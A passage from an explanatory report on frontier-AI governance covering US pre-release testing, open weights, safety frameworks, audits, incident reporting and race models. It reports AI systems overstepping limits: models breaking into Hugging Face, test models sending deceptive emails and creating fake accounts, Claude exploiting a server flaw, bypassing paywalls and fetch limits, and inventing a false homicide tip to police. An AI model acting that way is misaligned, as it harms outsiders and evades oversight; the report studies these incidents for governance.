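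An earlier draft had asked for 90 days. After companies complained about overregulation, Trump cancelled the draft's release, about two weeks before he signed the final order. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, the presidential adviser David Sacks won the shorter period and the voluntary terms while others were pushing for mandatory ones. Sacks and Ryan Baasch, another White House adviser, also sought the language against licensing. Both versions responded to the hacking abilities of new models, above all Anthropic's Mythos.

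Whether a month is enough depends on what officials want to know. They can run a fixed set of benchmarks in days. Testing whether a team of skilled attackers could get past the safeguards takes longer, and fixing any problems found takes longer still. A 90-day review would have found more problems, but it would also have made defenders wait longer for the model.

### The framework nobody outside may read

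The administration announced on 3 August that the arrangement was ready but did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or a starting date (Wang (2026), *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The next day officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to the plan. The text was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

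Nolan learned some of the terms from people familiar with the process. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk, but it does not clearly define either condition. Developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch. Officials from several agencies review the model in high-security environments that log all access, and the company's employees may have limited access to it during this time.

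If the last term does stop staff from using a model during the review, it would put internal use under some outside control for the first time. But that control would last only a month, and the developer could already have used the model internally for half a year before the review began. The model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face might never have reached such a review, because OpenAI had no plans to release it.

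On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the free-market group Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts, but wanted to know the standards, the structure and how the process works. They argued that a process known only to the largest companies could favour those companies, and that Congress needed to see it before writing a law on the same subject.

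Critics who wanted very different policies agreed on publication. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency to take over the work. Thierer's complaint has some force even though the order rules out a licence. A company that sells to the government, or fears its displeasure, may find it hard to decline a voluntary review, and nobody can judge how hard unless the terms are published.

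The government has good reason to keep the benchmarks secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, and a hostile state would learn from them what the US government considers most dangerous. Neither risk applies to the definition of a covered model, the length of the review or the way officials choose partners. The government could publish those and keep the tests classified.

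Government testing also carries some of the risks it is meant to reduce. In July the UK's AI Security Institute gave models internet access and switched off some of their cyber safeguards to measure their full abilities. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including sending deceptive emails and creating fake accounts. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute is now adding network controls and live monitoring. In the United States, the NSA also has a conflict of interest because it both protects American networks and spies on foreign ones. An agency with first access to an exceptional hacking model could use the flaws it finds for spying, so it may be slow to report them to the people who could fix them.

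### Partners first, then the public

Anthropic's limited release of Mythos gave banks and other partners time to repair their systems before attackers had a similar tool. OpenAI has two similar programmes. Daybreak gives vetted security specialists greater cyber capabilities than ordinary customers get, and GPT-6 Rosalind is a model that life scientists must apply to use. OpenAI described both in November as protections against attackers, because vetting lets it offer strong tools to some people but not everyone. Rosalind costs three times as much as its predecessor, so a small university laboratory could pass the vetting but be unable to pay.

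Early access is useful only if partners can act on what they find. Suppose a software company finds 600 flaws and its engineers can repair 15 a day. The repairs will take 40 days, so if the public gets the model after 30, attackers can use it to find the remaining 150. Customers stay exposed for longer because they also have to install the repairs. Any partner can use early access to protect itself, but a company that maintains widely used software also protects millions of others, so it is a better choice than a bank that repairs only its own systems.

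Early access also brings commercial advantages. A partner learns what the model can do, adapts its products and may have them ready on launch day, while its competitors start weeks later. Smaller hospitals and utilities gain least, although they often have the weakest defences. Trump's order told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools and, where appropriate, covered models. It also created a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can coordinate how they find flaws and distribute fixes. If the clearinghouse works, an organisation could benefit from an advanced model without having access to it.

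Nobody knows beforehand which defenders will need help, so any list of partners may leave some out. Hugging Face joined OpenAI's trusted access programme for cyber defence only after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. But each extra partner adds employees and contractors who could pass on access. Unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview on the day its restricted release began. Developers could admit more defenders at lower risk by giving them narrower tools, such as a service that examines only the customer's own code.

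Once a model launches publicly, the developer no longer chooses its users. Before launch, OpenAI runs further tests, publishes the results and, for its most capable models, invites outside testers. It also reviews alerts from internal use for signs that the model's behaviour has changed. After launch, investigators look across accounts for cyberattacks, distillation and work on biological weapons. The company can still add a filter, close accounts or withdraw the model. Withdrawal becomes harder over time because customers build their businesses on the service and object when it disappears.

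### Weights that anyone can download

Publishing the weights removes all those options. Thousands of people may have copies within a day, and the developer cannot recall them, see how people use them or patch them. Anyone with suitable computers can also train the model further until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. If researchers discover a year later that the model has an ability its developer missed, the developer can block it the same day in a closed service but not in downloaded copies.

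Before publishing a model, the developer should therefore also hire people to strip out its safeguards and train it on harmful tasks, and judge the release by what they achieve. Their results give only a lower limit on what the model could be made to do, because methods of improving finished models continue to advance.

One of the two main arguments for open weights concerns power. If only a few companies and the officials they deal with control the best models, they can decide who may use them, at what price and for what purpose. A university or a small country that has the weights needs no one's permission and cannot lose access because of a dispute with Washington or a change in a company's terms. The dispute over the secret US framework makes this worry more concrete, since US officials help choose who gets a model first.

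The other argument is about defence. Hugging Face relied on a Chinese model running on its own computers while dealing with the July break-in, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). A company under attack may well prefer to run a model itself, because it can then analyse stolen passwords and private logs without sending them to another firm. In Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Delangue called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". Hugging Face has an interest in that conclusion because it makes its money from shared models, but it was also the victim of the break-in.

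Attackers can download the same weights as defenders. Who benefits more depends on how fast defenders can make repairs, which probably differs by field. A software company can fix a flaw and send the repair to its customers within days. Nobody can update the human immune system that quickly, since a vaccine takes months at best. Delaying the publication of weights therefore helps much more with cyber abilities than with biological ones, where the sensible choice may be not to publish at all.

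Several proposals would have developers release open models in stages. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) suggests that developers of the most capable models consider gradual release. A developer could run the model as a public service for some months, then let vetted researchers work on the weights, and publish them only if neither step revealed serious problems. It could also wait until other models with the same abilities had been available for some time, when releasing another would add little danger. OpenAI expects open models to match the abilities behind the Hugging Face attack soon. If it is right, holding back mainly gives defenders more time.

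Critics of delay reply that a promise to publish later is easy to break, and that outside researchers find faults faster when they can examine the weights. In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the government not to restrict open weights for now, but to collect evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew.

Another approach is to leave the dangerous knowledge out of the model. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so the removal prevented about a sixth of the increase. General skill at programming and reasoning apparently accounts for most of the remaining increase, and a developer cannot remove that skill without ruining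 the product.

The removal still helps, since the model now fails 19 per cent of the test instead of 9.5 per cent, and the tasks it can no longer do may be the hardest. But anyone with the weights can try to teach the model the missing material again, and much of the writing on cyberattacks is public. Security staff who use the model also lose that knowledge. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* gives 4 November as the date the weights became available, so there were 12 days after the launch in which anyone could discover a problem while Moonshot could still have withheld them.

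The US framework appears to leave out open-weight models. Nolan notes that this omits the Chinese releases that worry US officials most, though a voluntary American review would have had little influence over them anyway. Some American developers may welcome one less obstacle, while others fear that customers will prefer closed models that the government has approved. Companies that work with open weights do not know whether they could submit a model for review.

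## Audits, boards, incident reports and whistleblowers

Outsiders could not check the repairs OpenAI made before it ended its September pause. To check a developer's commitment, they need a written claim that could turn out to be false, evidence for it, someone independent who can see that evidence, and a consequence if the claim is false.

An outside examiner can test a claim that only 40 named employees can read the weights of the newest model, but a promise to "restrict access to model weights" is too vague to test. The company can support the specific claim with its list of permissions and its log of every time someone opened the files. The examiner can compare the two, then search the network for copies that neither record covers. If the examiner finds that anyone else can read the weights, a regulator might fine the company, a customer might cancel a contract, or the board might delay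 a launch.

Anthropic has published an assessment that meets most of these conditions. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) examined the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, and judged it "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic released the report with reviews by its own staff and by METR, the research organisation that later investigated the Hugging Face attack. No decision depended on the verdict, because Anthropic produced the report as practice for duties it might take on later.

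Reviewers can also miss what a company leaves out. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February 2026 from very low to low. The February assessment had overlooked the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude, and 133 million conversations took place there without filters against biological weapons. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself in public, but a reviewer who checked only the reasoning in the first assessment might have found nothing wrong with it.

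### Triggers in company safety frameworks

Most of the written claims about future models are in safety frameworks, which twelve companies had published by the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains how a good framework would work, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and banking. The company first decides how much risk it will accept, stated as the probability and severity of harm. It then chooses a measurable sign of danger, such as a test score, and a measurable sign that its safeguards work, and sets a threshold for each. If the danger sign passes its threshold and the safeguards can't meet theirs, the company pauses development or deployment until they do.

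A hypothetical company might promise that once its model helps novices complete 30 per cent of a dangerous laboratory procedure, its security will withstand three months of attack by ten hired professionals. Anyone with access to the two test results could tell whether the company had kept its promise. The 30 per cent threshold should be lower than the level that would worry the company, because a model can improve sharply between tests.

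Frameworks are supposed to cover the security controls that stop a thief from taking the model and stop the model from copying itself out. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework tied these controls to RAND's scale. It was unusually clear, recommending roughly SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that can fully automate it, though without committing the company to those levels.

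Stelling and colleagues found that companies usually leave themselves more discretion. The companies set thresholds with words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. They say they "may consider" a pause, often without saying who would decide or who could veto it. Several measure risk relative to their competitors, so if a competitor lowers its standards, they can do the same without breaking any promise.

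### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues did the study at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They marked the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria and published a quotation and a reason for each mark. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

They also calculated a "peer ceiling" by taking the best mark any company received on each criterion. Suppose two criteria are equally weighted, and one company scores 75 and 0 while another scores 0 and 50. Their averages are 37.5 and 25, but a company that copied the better answer on each criterion would score 62.5. For the real frameworks, the ceiling was 54 per cent, three times the median, and a company could reach it using only commitments that its competitors had already made.

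| Part of the framework | What the company should set out | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | How it looks for known and unknown dangers | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk it accepts and how it measures risk | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Which safeguards it will use and how it tests them | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, and who checks the decision | 20% | 75% |

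The gap is widest in governance, possibly because companies can copy ordinary practice from other industries, though few had done so. Only Anthropic described in detail anything close to a dedicated risk executive, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Some of the other weak points have no established practice to copy. Most companies scored near zero on looking for unforeseen dangers, and their measures for preventing a loss of control over their models were mainly plans for research.

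These scores rate documents, and a company can behave better than its framework or ignore it. The graders mostly recorded whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. The criteria also came from SaferAI itself, since Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study, had led the earlier paper that proposed them. Someone who thinks nuclear power is a poor model for software would score the frameworks differently. Such a critic can use the published quotations to redo the scoring, but the quotations also make the complaint about vague wording hard to dismiss.

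Some commitments had also become weaker from one version to the next without a clear explanation. Companies can have good reasons to revise a policy as they learn more, but without a log of changes, outsiders can't tell whether a revision improves the policy or just weakens it. California can now fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, which previously had no consequence. The risk of a fine also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the wording vague.

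### What an auditor would see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) is the most detailed plan for putting independent auditors inside these companies. It proposes that private auditors, some commercial and some non-profit, verify developers' claims about safety and security and compare each developer's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would apply to developers whose models are no more than a year behind the state of the art.

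Auditors would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. They would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware, its internal use of unreleased models and how it makes safety decisions. The contractor platforms that Anthropic overlooked are a good argument for this breadth, because an auditor who had tested only the public version of Claude would have missed them.

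The plan gives auditors access to the model's internals, training records, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff. How much of this they see depends on the level of assurance, meaning how confident the final opinion is meant to be. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels.

At AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more confidential material, rely less on the company's claims and assess risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 need methods and organisations that do not exist yet. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

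The claim about 40 readers illustrates the difference. A low-level audit might accept the company's list of permissions and test whether the login system enforces it. A deeper one might draw names from the staff directory, interview people and search for forgotten copies. To rule out deception, the auditors would have to be sure that the company had not hidden a data centre from them or altered the logs before they arrived. Outsiders who see the word "audited" without the level could easily assume that the auditors had ruled out deception when they had only tested the login system against the company's own list.

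An audit also goes out of date when the company changes its model, software or staff, which may happen a week after the auditors leave. Brundage and colleagues want each audit opinion to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. Auditors would periodically review things that change slowly, such as safety culture, return after a major release or a serious incident, and use automated monitoring for settings that change daily.

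### Secrets, fees and the auditors' own standards

Brundage and colleagues suggest limiting the security risk of audits by showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. An AI system could also read documents that are too sensitive to share and summarize them for the auditors. The auditors would then depend on the summary being honest, and would need a way to test the system that wrote it.

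The published report could be a shortened version. The board and senior executives would get the full text, and in some cases regulators would too. Companies could correct factual errors but not shape the conclusions. Readers would have to trust that the company had removed passages for security rather than to avoid embarrassment, and confirmation from the auditor would make that easier.

Payment is a harder problem, because an auditor chosen and paid by the developer has a reason to avoid bad news. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors and developers to disclose their financial ties, set standard contract terms so that developers cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and make people wait before moving between jobs at developers and auditors. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay. Developers could, for instance, pay into a common fund that an independent body uses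 to hire auditors, though that body would also need protection from the developers.

AI auditors had no accreditation scheme and only immature standards in January 2026, when Brundage and colleagues recommended creating both. They also recommended an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the body that supervises the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Without these, a developer could hire almost anyone to audit it and announce that it had passed. The paper's co-authors include staff of UL Solutions, which sells testing and certification, and of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models. Such organisations have an interest in stricter rules on who may audit, which would bring them work and keep out cheaper competitors. The criticism is still sound, because buyers of audits can check for themselves that no common standard exists.

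Under this plan, audits are voluntary unless a government or customer requires them. Brundage and colleagues want public bodies to require audits when buying AI, particularly for health and defence, and want governments to decide quickly which AI risks insurers may exclude from their policies. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a strong reason to read the auditor's report carefully. The plan would also legally protect auditors and researchers who test systems in good faith.

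### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The first collective promise to hire outside auditors came eight months later, on 29 September 2026, when President Trump signed the accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI developer xAI. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Microsoft and Amazon signed the White House commitments of 2023 but not this accord.

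Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes the accord as having "four layers". The company puts technical controls on its models, an internal team monitors them, an external auditor examines them, and a committee of independent directors reviews the result. These are largely the governance measures that Stelling and colleagues found missing nine months earlier.

The September text had no dates. The companies agreed to some on 3 December at a meeting with the government's AI task force, known as the Super Intelligence Force, and the White House published them that evening. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

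| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have a committee of independent directors meet and check compliance |

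Oddly, each company will hire its auditor up to a month before it has to have the standards that the auditor would check. The standards are internal, so each of the six companies may have different ones. Directors who meet by the end of January can confirm that the standards exist, but will have little evidence of whether they work.

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company that signs a contract on December 31 has met its deadline even if the work starts the following summer. There is also no penalty for missing the deadline, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026).

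The dates are still an improvement on the 2023 commitments, which left outsiders to guess what a company had done. From 1 January, anyone can ask each company to name its auditor, and a company that wants to stay on good terms with the government would find it awkward to refuse. A useful answer would also include the auditor's fee, the scope of the work, the level of assurance and who will receive the findings. Open Magazine reports that the White House is considering turning the accord into binding rules.

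### What a board can do

The accord's last layer depends on directors who can overrule managers. A board has stronger legal powers than any auditor because it can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 but lacked the support to make the decision last. It reinstated him within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and most of the directors who had removed him then left the board.

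Directors also need to know what the company is doing, and a commitment to "aim to" hold one meeting does not ensure that. Helen Toner, one of those who left, said on a podcast in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. A committee that hears about safety only from the executives it supervises is in much the same position. It would be better informed if the external auditor and the head of the internal safety team reported to it directly, and if managers could not dismiss either of them without its consent.

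### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Audits and board meetings happen at intervals, so a public that wants to know about a failure in between has to rely on incident reports. Anthropic gave an unusually full one on 9 October 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour on real websites and servers:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
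- It submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone.
- It got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and described the real-world impact as minimal. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

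Anthropic told a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On one page, the model found an appeal for information about an unsolved murder, with a Philadelphia police form. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions banned logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out forms. A spam filter stopped the tip before it reached detectives.

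The model sent the tip on 18 July. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found it in its logs on 28 September. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

They waited 81 days, and for 72 of those Anthropic did not know of anything to report. Under a rule requiring a report within three days of discovery, they would have heard only six days sooner. Anthropic could have avoided the other ten weeks of delay only by reading its own logs sooner. It has switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

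Anthropic had been slow to discover a problem before. It had already disclosed more serious break-ins during tests of its models' hacking skills, and the earliest, in April, had gone unnoticed for about three months. Members of Congress pointed out this delay in a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, and noted that Anthropic started reviewing its evaluation transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The timing suggests that OpenAI's announcement prompted the review, in which case one company's report helped another find its own problem. The review began five days after the false tip, yet Anthropic took two more months to find the tip, perhaps because staff were looking for break-ins and a completed web form did not look like one.

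The members of Congress also complained that Anthropic had been unwilling to give them information they had requested, and asked for METR's full findings on the incidents. A company chooses what to include in a voluntary report. The police could add their own account of the Philadelphia case, but readers cannot ask the other organisations for theirs because Anthropic chose not to name them.

### What to report, to whom and how fast

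The government responded within days. According to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), a State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications, which prompted the task force to tell AI companies to report and fix any "rogue behavior" at once. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of talking a model out of its safeguards) and other problems. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October. It has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology.

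Two sets of rules written in 2025 are more exact: California's SB 53, a law on frontier developers, and the code of practice that developers can sign to show compliance with the European Union's AI Act.

| Scheme | What counts | Who receives the report | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US task force, October 2026 | Rogue behaviour by a company's products | Federal government | Immediately |
| California's SB 53 | A short list of critical incidents, including weight theft or loss of control that causes death or injury | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if people are in imminent danger |
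| EU code of practice | Serious incidents, including theft of weights | EU AI Office | 2 to 15 days from discovery, depending on the harm; 5 for a serious security breach |

How the rules define a reportable incident matters more than how soon it must be reported. Under California's wording, if a foreign state copied a frontier model's weights, the theft would not be reportable until someone had been hurt. The European code covers that theft directly. The false murder tip caused no injury and probably falls outside both definitions. The term "rogue behaviour" covers it, but is so broad that companies will have to guess what else it includes.

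A wide definition of an incident would capture near misses, which are often the least harmful way to learn of a fault. The same fault in a more persuasive model might have sent detectives after an innocent person. But a developer that runs millions of tests could overwhelm a small government office with trivial reports. A sensible compromise would be for companies to report serious harm, stolen weights and unauthorised actions against outsiders within days, and summarise lesser faults every few months.

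Officials also have to be careful with threats, because companies will monitor less if reporting brings only punishment. Anthropic drew criticism from the police and pressure from Washington because it had searched its logs and published what it found. A competitor that never searched its logs would have had nothing to disclose. A government could treat prompt disclosure leniently and reserve penalties for companies that conceal incidents or don't monitor at all.

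### Whistleblowers

Employees may be the only people who know about problems that their company hasn't looked for or has kept quiet about. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed.

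SB 53 turned part of this into law in California. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Large frontier developers must give them an anonymous internal channel for complaints, update the person complaining each month, and report the complaints to directors every quarter. The law also bars companies from punishing these employees for telling the state attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A contractor, or an engineer on another team who finds a problem, would have to rely on more general laws. Yet a tip from outside Anthropic revealed the misuse of Mythos Preview by contractors at data-labelling firms.

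Strict security makes whistleblowing harder. When a company divides its research into compartments, each employee sees only a small part of it, so an honest complaint may be mistaken. If only a dozen people know a secret, it is easy to guess who reported it anonymously. Monitoring software and documents marked with false details, which RAND recommends for catching spies, can identify whistleblowers just as well.

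Companies reasonably worry that an employee who takes a complaint to a newspaper may also reveal a training method or an unrepaired weakness, and some complaints come from people with a grudge. A company can address much of this by letting staff take complaints to an outsider who is allowed to see the secrets, such as a cleared official or the external auditor, and by barring its security team from using spy-catching tools to trace anyone who does. The outsider can then ask for the logs and check whether the employee was right. The auditors that the six companies are hiring this month could take on this role if their contracts allow employees to approach them without permission.

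## Why competing developers underinvest in security

Auditors and whistleblowers can show that a company's security is weak, but the company still decides whether to pay for better security. Its executives may want to protect the public and still spend too little, because other people bear much of the harm from a theft and because competitors may not be spending the money either.

### Who pays for a theft

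When a thief copies a company's model, the company still has the original, but it may lose customers to whoever sells the copy, and its reputation will suffer if the theft becomes known. If the thief uses the model to attack hospitals, however, the hospitals and their patients bear that harm. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality. A 2018 report by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy*, concluded that externalities may lead private companies to "rational underinvestment" in cybersecurity.

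The economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb built a widely used model of how much a company should spend on security, and in 2015 they and two colleagues extended it to include harm to outsiders. In the model, each extra dollar does less good than the one before, so a company stops spending when another dollar would save it less than a dollar.

To take invented numbers, suppose a developer has a 25 per cent chance of losing its weights if it spends nothing. A theft would cost the developer $400 million and everyone else $3.2 billion. Spending z million dollars reduces the chance of theft as follows:

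chance of theft = 0.25 ÷ (1 + z/25)

| Losses that the developer takes into account | Best amount to spend | Chance of theft | Expected loss to the developer | Expected loss to everyone, including the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own | $25 million | 12.5% | $50 million | $450 million |
| Everyone's | $125 million | 4.2% | $17 million | $150 million |

Spending the extra $100 million on security would prevent $300 million of expected harm, but only $33 million of that harm would fall on the developer. Executives who wanted to spend it anyway would have to justify an expected net loss of $67 million to their investors.

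Courts could narrow this gap by making careless companies compensate victims. Farrow and Szanton (2016), in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, extended the Gordon and Loeb models and examined legal cases to estimate how much of the harm to others companies end up paying for. People harmed by an attack using a stolen AI model would have a difficult case, because they would need to show which model the attacker had used and that its developer's carelessness had allowed the theft. A company also cannot pay out more than it owns, so even strict liability gives it little extra reason to prevent a disaster ten times worse than one that would already bankrupt it.

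### Five companies with similar models

A thief who wants a certain level of ability can steal from any company that has it. Suppose five companies hold similar models, and p₁ to p₅ are their chances of losing them in a given year. If the thefts are independent, meaning that one makes another neither more nor less likely, then:

chance that at least one company loses its model = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

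| Illustrative security of the five companies | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|
| All at 10% | 41% |
| One at 1%, four at 10% | 35% |
| Four at 1%, one at 10% | 14% |
| All at 1% | 4.9% |

The first company to improve its security cuts its own risk by nine-tenths but lowers the public's risk by only six percentage points, whereas the same improvement by the last company lowers it by almost nine. Each company can therefore say, with some truth, that its spending will make little difference while the others do nothing.

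In practice, thefts at different companies are unlikely to be independent. Farrow and Szanton's model allows for attackers who move on to an easier target. If the first company's improvement raised the risk at each of the other four from 10 to 12 per cent, the chance of at least one theft would be 40.6 per cent, compared with 41 per cent before anyone spent anything. Companies also use much of the same software. In the extreme case where a single shared flaw accounts for the whole 10 per cent risk, a thief can rob either all five or none, so the chance of at least one theft is only 10 per cent, but it stays at that level until all five companies have fixed the flaw.

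The five models may also differ in how useful they are to a thief. If one company is a year ahead, its security matters much more than the average security of the other four.

### What it takes to make a rule worth following

A government or an industry body could require all five companies to improve. To see when a company that cares only about money would obey, let c be the cost of complying and L the reduction in its own expected losses from theft. If the company ignores the rule, it saves c but gives up L. It also has a chance q of being caught and paying a penalty F, which costs it q × F on average. It complies if:

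c ≤ L + qF

Suppose complying costs a company $500 million and reduces its own expected losses by $200 million, and inspectors catch half of all violators. Complying makes financial sense for the company only if 500 ≤ 200 + 0.5F, where F is the penalty in millions of dollars, so the penalty has to be at least $600 million. If inspectors caught only one violator in ten, it would have to be at least $3 billion. California's law on frontier developers caps fines at $1 million per violation.

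Better inspection can thus deter as effectively as a much larger fine, and it is easier to defend in court. The penalty could also be a cancelled government contract or a three-month delay to a launch, either of which could easily cost a leading developer more than $600 million.

Part of the $500 million may be business that the company loses to faster competitors while its engineers work under stricter rules. Say this part is $350 million, and guards, hardware and staff cost the other $150 million. If every company complied, none would lose business to faster competitors, so each would pay $150 million to avoid $200 million in losses and come out $50 million ahead. But any one of them could do better still by quietly ignoring the rule and taking customers from the rest.

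### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how far competitors might go in cutting corners for speed. Their model concerns AI safety in general, but a developer can gain time by skimping on security too. It works as follows:

1. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. The number of teams is n.
2. Each team has a capability somewhere between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. When µ is large, skill mostly decides the race. When it is small, a team can gain a lot by cutting corners.
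3. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
4. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.
5. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
6. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The letter e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

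Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. Take the case where nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/µ. But it would have won one race in n anyway, and those wins are now slightly more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when:

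s = µ/(en)

For five teams with µ = 2 and e = 1, the safety level is 2/5, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If the formula gives a number above 1, the teams choose complete safety.

The model's least expected result is that knowledge can make the race more dangerous. With e = 1, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
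|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Five teams, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Once all the capabilities are known, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. At e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster, because anything safer would let the second team overtake it. A leader that is 1 or more ahead can choose complete safety without being overtaken. Teams that know none of the capabilities cannot tell whether the race is close, so they weigh that possibility against the others and choose a moderate level of safety.

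Publishing every team's capability can be safer than letting each team know only its own when cutting corners gains a lot and enmity between teams is low. With two teams and both µ (the importance of capability relative to cutting corners) and e (enmity) at 0.5, the risk is 67 per cent if capabilities are public and 78 per cent if they are private. Lower enmity always reduces the risk. In the two-team race with µ = 2 and full information, halving e reduces it from 42 to 23 per cent.

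### How well the race model fits AI companies

These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The model assumes a single race with one winner, while real developers release new AI systems every few months and several of them make money. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that companies may instead be in a perpetual race to stay ahead. They would still have a reason to hurry, particularly if they were close together, but a company that came second with one release could try again with the next.

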